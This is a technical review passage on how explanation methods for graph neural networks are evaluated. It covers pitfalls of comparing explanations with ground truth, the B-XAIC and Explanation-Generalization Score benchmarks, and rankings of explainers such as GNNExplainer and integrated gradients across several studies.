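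If a graph has several correct explanations, *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* compares the explainer's output with each and keeps the highest Jaccard overlap. If a graph contains two house motifs, for example, an explainer can score 1 by returning either. This prevents some unfair penalties, but an explainer also scores 1 if it returns the first house when the model used only the second.

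### Why a faithful explanation can be marked wrong

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, object that a network may reach the right label without using the evidence in the known explanation. A faithful explanation then scores low, and one that misdescribes the network can score high. Funke and colleagues call this a dilemma, because collecting the true explanation of a prediction would require knowing how the trained model reached it. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, also warns that it isn't always clear whether the model used the ground truth.

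*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises the pitfalls that Faber and colleagues identified, one of which comes from bias terms. Suppose a model tells houses from rings by giving "house" a score of 5 if the graph contains a triangle and 0 otherwise, and always giving "ring" a score of 2. The model is right every time, but it never detects a ring. On a ring graph, no edge supports the prediction, so a faithful explanation is empty. The ground truth is the five ring edges, so this explanation gets a recall of 0.

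*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) points out that the complete house isn't always the best ground truth, because a model may need only the triangle or the square inside it to predict correctly. If the model uses the triangle, the faithful explanation has three edges and a Jaccard overlap of 0.50 with the house. An explainer that wrongly returns the square, with four edges, gets 0.67. If the model instead detects any node with three neighbours, the edges of node 2 and those of node 5 explain it equally well, but node 2's edges score 0.50 and node 5's score only 2/7, or 0.29, because one of them is the joining edge.

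The opposite error occurs when a trivial method finds the motif. Such methods include marking a node's nearest neighbours or ranking nodes by personalised PageRank, which measures how easily a random walk from one node reaches the others. An even simpler method works in the running example, which is to add up the round-2 values of each edge's two ends in the first table. The six house edges get between 25 and 29, and the other four edges get at most 24. Ranking edges by this sum gives an AUC of 1 and a Jaccard overlap of 1 at six edges, although it uses no learned weights. Only a comparison with such baselines can show whether an explainer's high score is meaningful.

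An explainer can also score low because the network was poorly trained. If the network classifies many graphs wrongly, it may not have learned to detect houses, and then no explainer can show that it uses them.

Finally, the architecture may force the network to process edges outside the motif. In a graph convolutional network, the joining edge changes the weights on edges 3–5 and 4–5, as calculated earlier, so even a network that detects only houses depends on the joining edge. An explainer that marks this edge describes the network correctly but scores lower on precision.

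Some comparisons are still useful despite these pitfalls. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) found that a score combining the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency correlated strongly with how well explanations matched the known answer on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a version of MUTAG. That would be surprising if the networks had ignored the motifs. But in *Towards Robust Fidelity*, ordinary fidelity disagreed with the known answer on Tree-Cycles. Agreement between faithfulness and the known answer therefore seems to depend on the faithfulness measure and on the explanations compared.

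### Benchmarks designed to avoid the pitfalls

Faber and colleagues proposed three synthetic benchmarks and used them to evaluate several gradient methods, GNNExplainer and PGMExplainer. In the code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, the benchmarks are named "infection", "community" and "saturation". The saturation benchmark is used for an experiment on negative evidence, meaning evidence against the predicted class.

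An infection task can be designed so that the network needs the whole known explanation. Suppose node 5 of the running example is infected and every node's label is its distance from the infection. Node 1 has the label 2, and the only path of that length is 5–3–1. A network can't work out the distance if either edge is missing. Node 2 also has the label 2, but two paths lead to it, 5–3–2 and 5–4–2, so a careful evaluator would leave it out of the test. Even for node 1, the path isn't the complete reason, since the label also requires that no infected node is closer.

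Testing whether an explainer finds negative evidence requires a different task. Suppose a node's label depends on whether most of its neighbours are red or blue, and it has three red neighbours and two blue ones. The blue neighbours are evidence against the label "red", but the model has to process them to determine the majority. The correct explanation therefore includes all five neighbours, and an explainer that returns only the three red ones fails the test.

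In their 2026 data sets, Zhang and colleagues make shortcuts harder by creating each negative graph from a positive one. They use ShapeGGen to plant triangles or pentagons, then delete one random edge from every motif to make the negative graph. In the running example, this could remove the floor. Node 2 would still have three neighbours, so a model that detects such nodes would wrongly predict "house". Training would discourage that shortcut, although other partial patterns might still work.

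B-XAIC deals with the bias problem by scoring graphs without the pattern separately. If a molecule contains no boron, no atom is more responsible for the answer "no boron" than any other. Proszewska and colleagues therefore expect roughly equal attributions and check for outliers. With $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ as the quartiles of the attributions, an explanation passes if every attribution lies between

$$Q_1 - 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1) \qquad \text{and} \qquad Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

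The null score is the share of explanations that pass. Rescaling all the attributions doesn't change the result, so explainers with different scales can be compared. But the rule tests for outliers rather than equality, so an explanation that gives five edges 0.9 and the other five 0.1 passes, while one that gives nine edges 0.50 and the tenth 0.51 fails.

The table shows results for a graph isomorphism network, averaged over the tasks. The AUC covers the molecules that contain a pattern. A dash means the benchmark reports no score of that kind.

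| Explainer | Nodes: null score | Nodes: AUC | Edges: null score | Edges: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Deconvolution | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| FlowX | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.98 | 0.76 | – | – |
| SubgraphX | 0.94 | 0.74 | – | – |
| PGExplainer | – | – | 0.02 | 0.72 |
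| Equal attributions everywhere (calculated) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Gradient methods located patterns well but often singled out atoms in molecules without the pattern. PGExplainer found the right edges best, but 98% of its explanations for molecules without the pattern had outliers. The last row, which isn't from the paper, shows why the two scores shouldn't be averaged. An explainer that gives everything the same attribution averages 0.75, which is higher than 11 of the 14 node explainers tested and every edge explainer. Proszewska and colleagues give the average only as a summary and warn that it can hide a weakness.

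A low null score isn't necessarily a fault in a gradient method. The paper notes that the network's output remains unevenly sensitive to atoms even when none of them is relevant. If so, the gradients reflect a real property of the network, and the method scores low because it shows this sensitivity rather than an absence of evidence.

### Checking that the network uses the rule

Proszewska and colleagues also tested whether their networks relied on the known correct explanation. They replaced the atoms in that explanation with carbon, kept the original labels and measured the F1 score of the predictions.

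| Task | F1, original molecules (%) | F1, atoms replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Boron | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| Phosphorus | 99.9 | 0.9 |
| Halogen | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| Indole | 99.3 | 8.6 |
| PAINS | 94.0 | 39.6 |

This is strong evidence that the network used the right atoms in the three single-atom tasks. The evidence is weaker for indole, because eight of its nine ring atoms are already carbon. The replacement changes only the nitrogen, so it shows that the network depends on the nitrogen but not that it uses both rings. The test can't be used for the ring tasks, where the type of atom doesn't matter. On PAINS, the network still detected many patterns after the replacement, so it must have relied partly on something else.

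The networks were also 98% to 100% accurate on the single-atom and indole tasks when tested on random combinations of atoms, many of them chemically impossible. A shortcut based on what drug-like molecules usually look like would probably have failed on these combinations.

Weak training remains a problem for one task, detecting large rings. The network's weighted F1, which gives more weight to the more common class, was 93.0%, but a model that always predicted "no" would score 91.6%, because only 5.7% of the molecules have a large ring. With both classes weighted equally, F1 was 70.0%. Restricting the evaluation to correct predictions hardly changed most explainers' scores, but a correct prediction can still come from the wrong evidence.

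A comparison of architectures also supports Faber and colleagues. On the four tasks about larger structures, networks that predicted better also had better node explanations, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.93. On the single-atom tasks, which nearly every network solved, the correlations were between −0.13 and 0.20. Explanation scores on the harder tasks therefore partly measure how well the network predicts.

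B-XAIC is less helpful against redundant evidence and trivial explanations. Its correct explanation includes every occurrence of a pattern. If a molecule has two chlorine atoms and the explainer gives one of them an attribution of 1 and every other atom 0, the AUC is 0.75, even though either chlorine atom is enough to determine the label. A method that marks the rarest element in a molecule would find most boron atoms without using the network.

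Proszewska and colleagues propose applying the explainer to the exact rule instead of a trained network. The correct explanation is then certain, but an explainer that works on a short formula may still fail on a network with thousands of weights.

### Training a new network with the explanation

The Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS), which Zhang and colleagues published in February 2026, doesn't compare the explanation with a known answer. It is based on the assumption that the causes of a label stay the same when other properties of the data change. A network that concentrates on those causes should therefore do better on unfamiliar graphs. The score is the relative gain from guiding a new network with the explanations of explainer *E*:

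$$\text{EGS}(E) = \frac{\text{Perf}_{\text{OOD}}(\text{GNN}^{E}_{\text{guided}}) - \text{Perf}_{\text{OOD}}(\text{GNN}_{\text{base}})}{\text{Perf}_{\text{OOD}}(\text{GNN}_{\text{base}})} \times 100\%$$

OOD stands for "out of distribution". Performance is measured as balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. If guidance raises balanced accuracy from 0.80 to 0.85, EGS is 6.25%.

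The guided network receives the whole graph, but its training loss has an extra penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c + \lambda \sum_v \left(a_v \sum_c \nabla_v \log \hat{y}_c\right)^2$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. In the second, $a_v$ is 1 for nodes outside the explanation and 0 for nodes inside it, $\nabla_v$ is the gradient with respect to the features of node *v*, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The network therefore learns to respond less to the features of nodes outside the explanation. Those nodes and their edges remain in the graph, so they can still affect the prediction.

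The experiments used the triangle and pentagon data sets and two sets of molecules, MUTAG and Fluoride-Carbonyl. Zhang and colleagues divided each data set into four parts by a property such as molecular weight or the number of motifs, trained on one part and tested on the others. The synthetic sets had three such properties and the molecular sets four, which gives 12 and 16 training parts. With five training runs per part, four architectures, and ten kinds of training (no guidance, the known answer or one of eight explainers), the total is

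$$(2 \times 16 \times 5 + 2 \times 12 \times 5) \times 10 \times 4 = 11{,}200 \text{ models}$$

With the known answer as a guide, all 32 gains in the main table for the graph attention network were positive. The highest were 10.58% on TRIANGLE and 10.35% on MUTAG, and the lowest was 0.01%. These figures are probably too high, because each part's final score is the maximum over the three other parts. If guidance had no effect and the three results varied independently around 0, the maximum would still be positive in seven cases out of eight. Even then, the chance of all 32 gains being positive would be only about 1%, so the known answer probably did help.

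Using expert annotations as a guide didn't always help. On Fluoride-Carbonyl, the graph isomorphism network still had negative scores for two of the four parts. A negative score doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the annotations may be incomplete, or that this architecture may conflict with the guidance.

### Why many explainers scored zero

On TRIANGLE, many explainers had an EGS of exactly 0, mainly because of how Zhang and colleagues process the explanations. They keep the top 30% of nodes in each graph and find the most common connected pattern, which must have at least three nodes for synthetic graphs. They then mark every occurrence of that pattern in every positive graph.

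The most common pattern was often a path of three nodes, which occurs nearly everywhere. In the running example, every node lies on such a path, so the procedure marks all nine. The penalty then has no nodes to act on, so the guided network trains exactly like the unguided one.

Even an explainer that returns only correct nodes can score 0 this way. Keeping 30% of nine nodes, rounded up, leaves three. If an explainer returns nodes 1, 2 and 3, the pattern is a triangle, which occurs only in the roof. If it returns nodes 2, 4 and 5, which are also in the house, the pattern is a path, which provides no guidance. An explainer that scores 0 may therefore be useless, or it may have returned correct nodes that form a common shape.

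The problem is smaller for molecules because atoms and bonds have types, so even a two-atom pattern can be specific. On MUTAG, most explainers had positive scores, but well below the known correct explanation. Multiplying inputs by their gradients gave negative scores for two of the four parts.

### The original model or the causes in the data

EGS measures how useful an explanation is for training another network, so it can penalise a faithful explainer. Suppose the houses in the training data usually have a chain attached, and the original network relies on the chain. A faithful explainer marks the chain, so the guided network also relies on it and fails on new graphs where houses have no chain. An explainer that marks the house scores better, although it misdescribes the original network.

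Zhang and colleagues chose this aim deliberately, because a high fidelity score doesn't guarantee that an explanation reflects the process that generated the data. This objection to fidelity is reasonable for a chemist who wants to know what makes a molecule toxic, but not for an auditor who wants to know why a particular network rejected the molecule. They also report that the known answers were highly faithful to the guided networks. This shows that the guidance worked, but the original networks were not guided and may have used other evidence.

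The EGS rates an explainer's most common pattern, so it can't show whether the explanation of one particular molecule is right. It is more informative alongside a faithfulness test of the original network. If an explanation is faithful but has a negative EGS, the network may have learned a shortcut. Before drawing that conclusion, an evaluator should check that the known answer, or another trusted pattern, gets a positive score with the same architecture.

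## How explanation methods rank when several criteria are applied

Several research groups have scored many explainers on more than one criterion in a single experiment, and no explainer has ranked first on every criterion. The order often changes with the network or the data. In 2020, Sanchez-Lengeling and others scored explainers on accuracy, consistency, faithfulness and stability. In 2022, *GraphFramEx* compared explainers on real-world graphs by its characterization score, and *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* scored them on agreement with a known answer, faithfulness, stability and fairness.

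### Comparisons from 2022 and 2023

Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, tested twelve explainers on eight architectures and six synthetic data sets, four with labels for whole graphs and two with labels for nodes. They measured agreement with the known answer by AUC. To measure fidelity, they cut each soft mask at 99 thresholds, averaged fidelity+ and fidelity− over the cuts, and took the harmonic mean of the two averages, which gives a score much like the characterization score. On the data sets with node labels, they used only fidelity−, because removing an explanation can remove the node being classified.

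SubgraphX had the best average rank on both criteria for graph labels, and GNNExplainer had the best on both for node labels. Explainers that score edges did better on graph labels than those that score nodes, but worse on node labels. The rankings leave out some difficult cases because Longa and colleagues dropped networks with a training accuracy below 95%, which excluded GAT and GraphSAGE from three of the four graph data sets. They also ranked each combination of network and explainer by its best-explained class. A network may detect one class and predict the other by default, so this method hides how poorly explainers do on the default class.

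Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *GNNX-BENCH*, tested only methods that alter the graph, and so left out gradients. Their main score was the share of predictions that stay the same when the network receives only the explanation. No method led on every data set, and they recommended RCExplainer or GNNExplainer. (RCExplainer, from a 2021 paper by Bajaj and others, is not the RC-Explainer in the contrastivity experiment.)

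GNNExplainer was also the least repeatable of the five methods run with three different seeds on the same network. The table shows the average Jaccard overlap between runs for explanations of ten edges. The last column, which isn't from the paper, estimates the overlap of two random choices in a graph of average size.

| Data set | Edges per graph | GNNExplainer | RCExplainer | Random (estimate) |
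|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 16 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| MUTAG (a small version, 188 molecules) | 20 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| Mutagenicity | 31 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| NCI1 | 32 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| PROTEINS | 73 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| IMDB-B | 97 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.05 |

The larger a dataset's graphs, the lower GNNExplainer's overlap, so its 0.80 on AIDS reflects the small size of the molecules more than the explainer itself. RCExplainer's overlap hardly depends on graph size.

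Kosan and colleagues also compared explanations of a GCN with explanations of three other architectures. Averaged over the six data sets, GNNExplainer's overlap was 0.44 across architectures and 0.46 between runs on one network, so its randomness could account for nearly all of the apparent difference between architectures. RCExplainer's overlap fell from 0.83 between runs to 0.52 across architectures, which suggests that the architecture affects its explanations. PGExplainer had the highest average across architectures, 0.55.

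### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The July 2026 benchmark by Nerini and colleagues covers node and edge prediction on five data sets, for ten tasks in total. They explained 100 predictions per task on two-layer GCNs and GATs, generating about 2 million explanations. The table gives their results for node classification. "Pertinence", their score for the deletion test in the first section, is the share of steps at which the explainer's order beats a random one. The last column shows how many edges they had to remove, in the explainer's order, to change the prediction, up to a limit of 100.

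| Explainer | Pertinence, features | Pertinence, edges | Edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 | 37.0 |
| Input × gradient | 0.94 | 0.86 | 38.4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.61 | 0.84 | 39.6 |
| Deconvolution | 0.58 | 0.84 | 39.6 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.87 | 0.75 | 43.1 |
| Plain gradient | 0.61 | 0.68 | 42.1 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 42.8 |
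| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 | 61.4 |

Integrated gradients and input × gradient also scored best or close to best on the other three kinds of task. Their scores differed by at most 0.01, far less than the spread across data sets and networks, but integrated gradients took roughly 40 times as long. Nerini and colleagues therefore recommend input × gradient as the default.

Their results challenge the earlier recommendation of GNNExplainer, whose edge rankings scored between 0.48 and 0.60 on all four kinds of task, close to chance. They suggest that GNNExplainer and GraphMask do worse because they have no access to the network's internals. That can't be right as stated, because both methods train their masks with gradients that pass through the network. A more likely reason is that GNNExplainer learns to keep what preserves the prediction. Kosan and colleagues measured how well the kept part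 does this, while pertinence measures the effect of removal. This can't be the whole reason, because GNNExplainer had the largest removal effect of three explainers on the attention network tested by Li, Yang and colleagues.

The new benchmark didn't include SubgraphX, PGExplainer or RCExplainer, so it doesn't overturn the results for them. Nerini and colleagues required every explainer to handle classification and regression, score both features and edges, and have an open-source licence. GNNExplainer is the only explainer in both their benchmark and *GNNX-BENCH*.

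Two other recent comparisons support gradient methods. In the 2025 B-XAIC benchmark, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients found the right atoms most often. In May 2026, *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* chose integrated gradients for GIN and GAT because its explanations agreed with known answers. For graph kernel networks, which compare parts of a graph with learned patterns, a Shapley-based method gave better explanations and ran faster.

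| Comparison | Criterion | Leader | Where the order changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* | Stability | PGExplainer | Close to random on faithfulness |
| Longa and colleagues | Known answer and fidelity | SubgraphX, for graph labels | GNNExplainer leads for node labels |
| Kosan and colleagues | Keeping only the explanation | RCExplainer or GNNExplainer | GNNExplainer is last on agreement between runs |
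| Kosan and colleagues | Agreement across architectures | PGExplainer | RCExplainer leads across seeds |
| B-XAIC | Known answer, atoms | Guided backpropagation | PGMExplainer leads on molecules without the pattern |
| Nerini and colleagues | Removal, compared with random orders | Integrated gradients, input × gradient | GNNExplainer is third on features, seventh on edges |
| *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* | Known answer | Integrated gradients, for GIN and GAT | A Shapley-based method leads for graph kernel networks |

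### Which criteria agree with each other

Longa and colleagues plotted fidelity against agreement with the known answer, but described the relationship only in words. In their Grid-House data set, positive graphs contain both a grid and a house, and negative graphs contain only one of them. For the positive class, explainers that did well on one criterion also did well on the other. For the negative class, high agreement went with low fidelity. This would make sense if the networks detect the combination and predict "negative" by default, because an explainer that marks a lone house would then match the known answer but not what the network used. For tasks where the network labels nodes, the two criteria were mostly unrelated.

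The averages published by Nerini and colleagues allow a rough calculation of rank correlations for other pairs of criteria. Pertinence and the number of removals rank the eight explainers almost identically, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.99 for edges and features on the two classification tasks, where a positive value means that the criteria agree. This agreement is expected because both scores come from the same sequence of deletions. Nerini and colleagues report no significant trade-off between faithfulness and compactness, but their definitions left little room for one.

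Feature pertinence and edge pertinence agree much less, with correlations of about 0.6 on both tasks. If an evaluator has to omit a measure, the count of removals is therefore a better choice than either feature or edge attribution.

### Why the rankings differ

**Architecture.** Longa and colleagues found GIN the hardest network to explain when it labelled whole graphs, but the easiest by fidelity when it labelled nodes. In *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, integrated gradients scored 0.51 for GIN and 0.26 for GAT on matching the known answer in BA-2motifs. Depth may also matter, since GraphMask was the worst explainer for the two-layer networks in the 2026 benchmark but had by far the largest removal effect on the 64-layer network in the experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues. The advice from Nerini and colleagues to avoid GraphMask may therefore not hold for deep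 networks.

Longa and colleagues used only synthetic data sets, and Groß and colleagues warn that conclusions from a few synthetic data sets often fail on real graphs. The explanation planted in a synthetic data set can also be incomplete. In a data set called Stars, the label depends on the number of star-shaped patterns attached to a random graph. When Longa and colleagues gave their networks only the stars, every network predicted the class with the most stars, whether the input had one star or four. An explainer that identified exactly the planted stars would therefore have had poor fidelity on the other two classes.

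Adding edges to explanations doesn't always preserve more predictions. Kosan and colleagues saw PGExplainer preserve fewer predictions at some larger explanation sizes on the small version of MUTAG, because the effect of an edge depends on which edges are already there. The ranking of two explainers can therefore change when the evaluator allows a few more edges.

Longa and colleagues converted edge attributions into node attributions by averaging over each node's edges. Suppose an explainer gives the six house edges of the running example a score of 1 and the other four edges 0. Nodes 1 to 4 then score 1, but node 5 scores 2/3 because one of its three edges is the joining edge, so the explanation loses node 5 at a third of the thresholds. If the output is 0.90 on the full graph, 0.85 on the complete house and 0.12 on nodes 1 to 4 alone, fidelity− averages (2/3) × 0.05 + (1/3) × 0.78 = 0.29.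 It would be 0.05 if the house stayed complete at every threshold. The AUC is still 1. The conversion can therefore create a gap between the two criteria that neither the network nor the explainer caused.

Soft masks can also hide disagreement between runs. Nerini and colleagues scale two edge masks to length 1, giving $\hat{s}_1$ and $\hat{s}_2$, and compute

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\hat{s}_1 - \hat{s}_2\|$$

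GNNExplainer scores at least 0.96 on this measure, although Kosan and colleagues found little overlap between its sets of top ten edges. The networks and data differ, but the measure alone could produce such a contrast. If one run gives three edges the scores (0.55, 0.50, 0.45) and the next gives (0.45, 0.50, 0.55), the ranking is reversed but the agreement is still 0.92. Nerini and colleagues describe 0 as completely random and accept values of 0.80 or more, but long masks of unrelated random scores between 0 and 1 get about 0.65, so their threshold is less strict than it looks.

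**Tuning.** CF² and CF-GNNExplainer both look for a small change that flips a prediction. The paper that introduced CF² reported that CF² did better than CF-GNNExplainer. Kosan and colleagues changed one weight in CF²'s objective to make it concentrate on flipping predictions, and found the opposite on most measures. With that setting, CF² flipped only 24% of predictions on Tree-Cycles and changed 4.6 edges on average, while CF-GNNExplainer flipped 50% and changed about one.

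**Random baselines.** None of the twelve explainers in the comparison by Longa and colleagues was random, so their ranks don't show how far the winner was from chance. Nerini and colleagues build random orders into the score, but they count a tie as a failure. If a share *t* of the steps are ties, a random order wins only (1 − *t*)/2 of the steps on average. GraphMask's 0.43 would be the chance level if 14% of the steps were ties. Nerini and colleagues mention the ties, but in their guidelines they still describe any score below 0.5 as worse than random. Running a random explainer through the same test would give the correct baseline for each data set.

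### Choosing a method for an engineer and for a chemist

Users with different goals can need different evidence about an explainer. For example, an engineer may want to know why a two-layer GCN flagged an honest account in a payment network, while a chemist whose network predicts whether molecules kill a bacterium may want to find the group of atoms responsible.

| Criterion | Engineer | Chemist |
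|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Needs it | Needs it as a first check |
| Dependence on trained weights | Needs it | Needs it |
| Agreement between runs | Needs it | Can average over runs |
| Known correct answer | Can drop it | Needs it, from a related task |
| Consistency across networks | Can drop it | Needs it |
| Contrastivity | Can drop it | Can drop it |
| Speed | Needs it for interactive work | Can drop it |

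An explainer that returns what fraud experts consider suspicious could hide a bug, so agreement with a known answer could mislead the engineer. Input × gradient is a sensible first choice here because it scores both features and edges, took at most 0.03 seconds per explanation in the 2026 benchmark, and gives the same explanation every time.

The engineer should still check the method on the company's own data, since Nerini and colleagues found that pertinence doesn't transfer reliably. They suggest starting with 50 to 100 predictions and requiring a pertinence of at least 0.6. The method also can't show that a missing entry, recorded as 0, triggered the flag, because it gives every feature with the value 0 an attribution of 0. Integrated gradients can show this if the engineer compares the account with a typical one instead of with all zeros. The engineer can then test the diagnosis directly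 by changing the suspected feature and rerunning the network.

The chemist can't rely on the same benchmark, because it contains no labels for whole graphs. SubgraphX ranked first on tasks with such labels in the comparison by Longa and colleagues, and it returns connected pieces, which are easy to read as chemical groups. But integrated gradients found the right atoms more reliably on the real molecules of B-XAIC, which are closer to the chemist's problem. Integrated gradients is therefore the better choice, but only for molecules the network correctly classifies as active, because it often highlights atoms when the pattern is absent.

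Before using an explanation method on the new task, the chemist should test it on similar molecules whose active group is known, with the same architecture, and compare the results with those from an untrained network. The next step is to train several networks on the new task and look for groups that recur in their explanations. A recurring group may still be a shortcut that all the networks learned from the same data. The chemist can partly check for this with the Explanation-Generalization Score of Zhang and colleagues, which uses unfamiliar molecules.

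Groups other than this one may also matter. When Kosan and colleagues removed the subgraphs given as explanations and retrained the network, it often predicted about as well as before. The chemist should therefore repeat the search on active molecules that lack this group, and then make laboratory measurements on pairs of molecules that differ only in whether they contain it.
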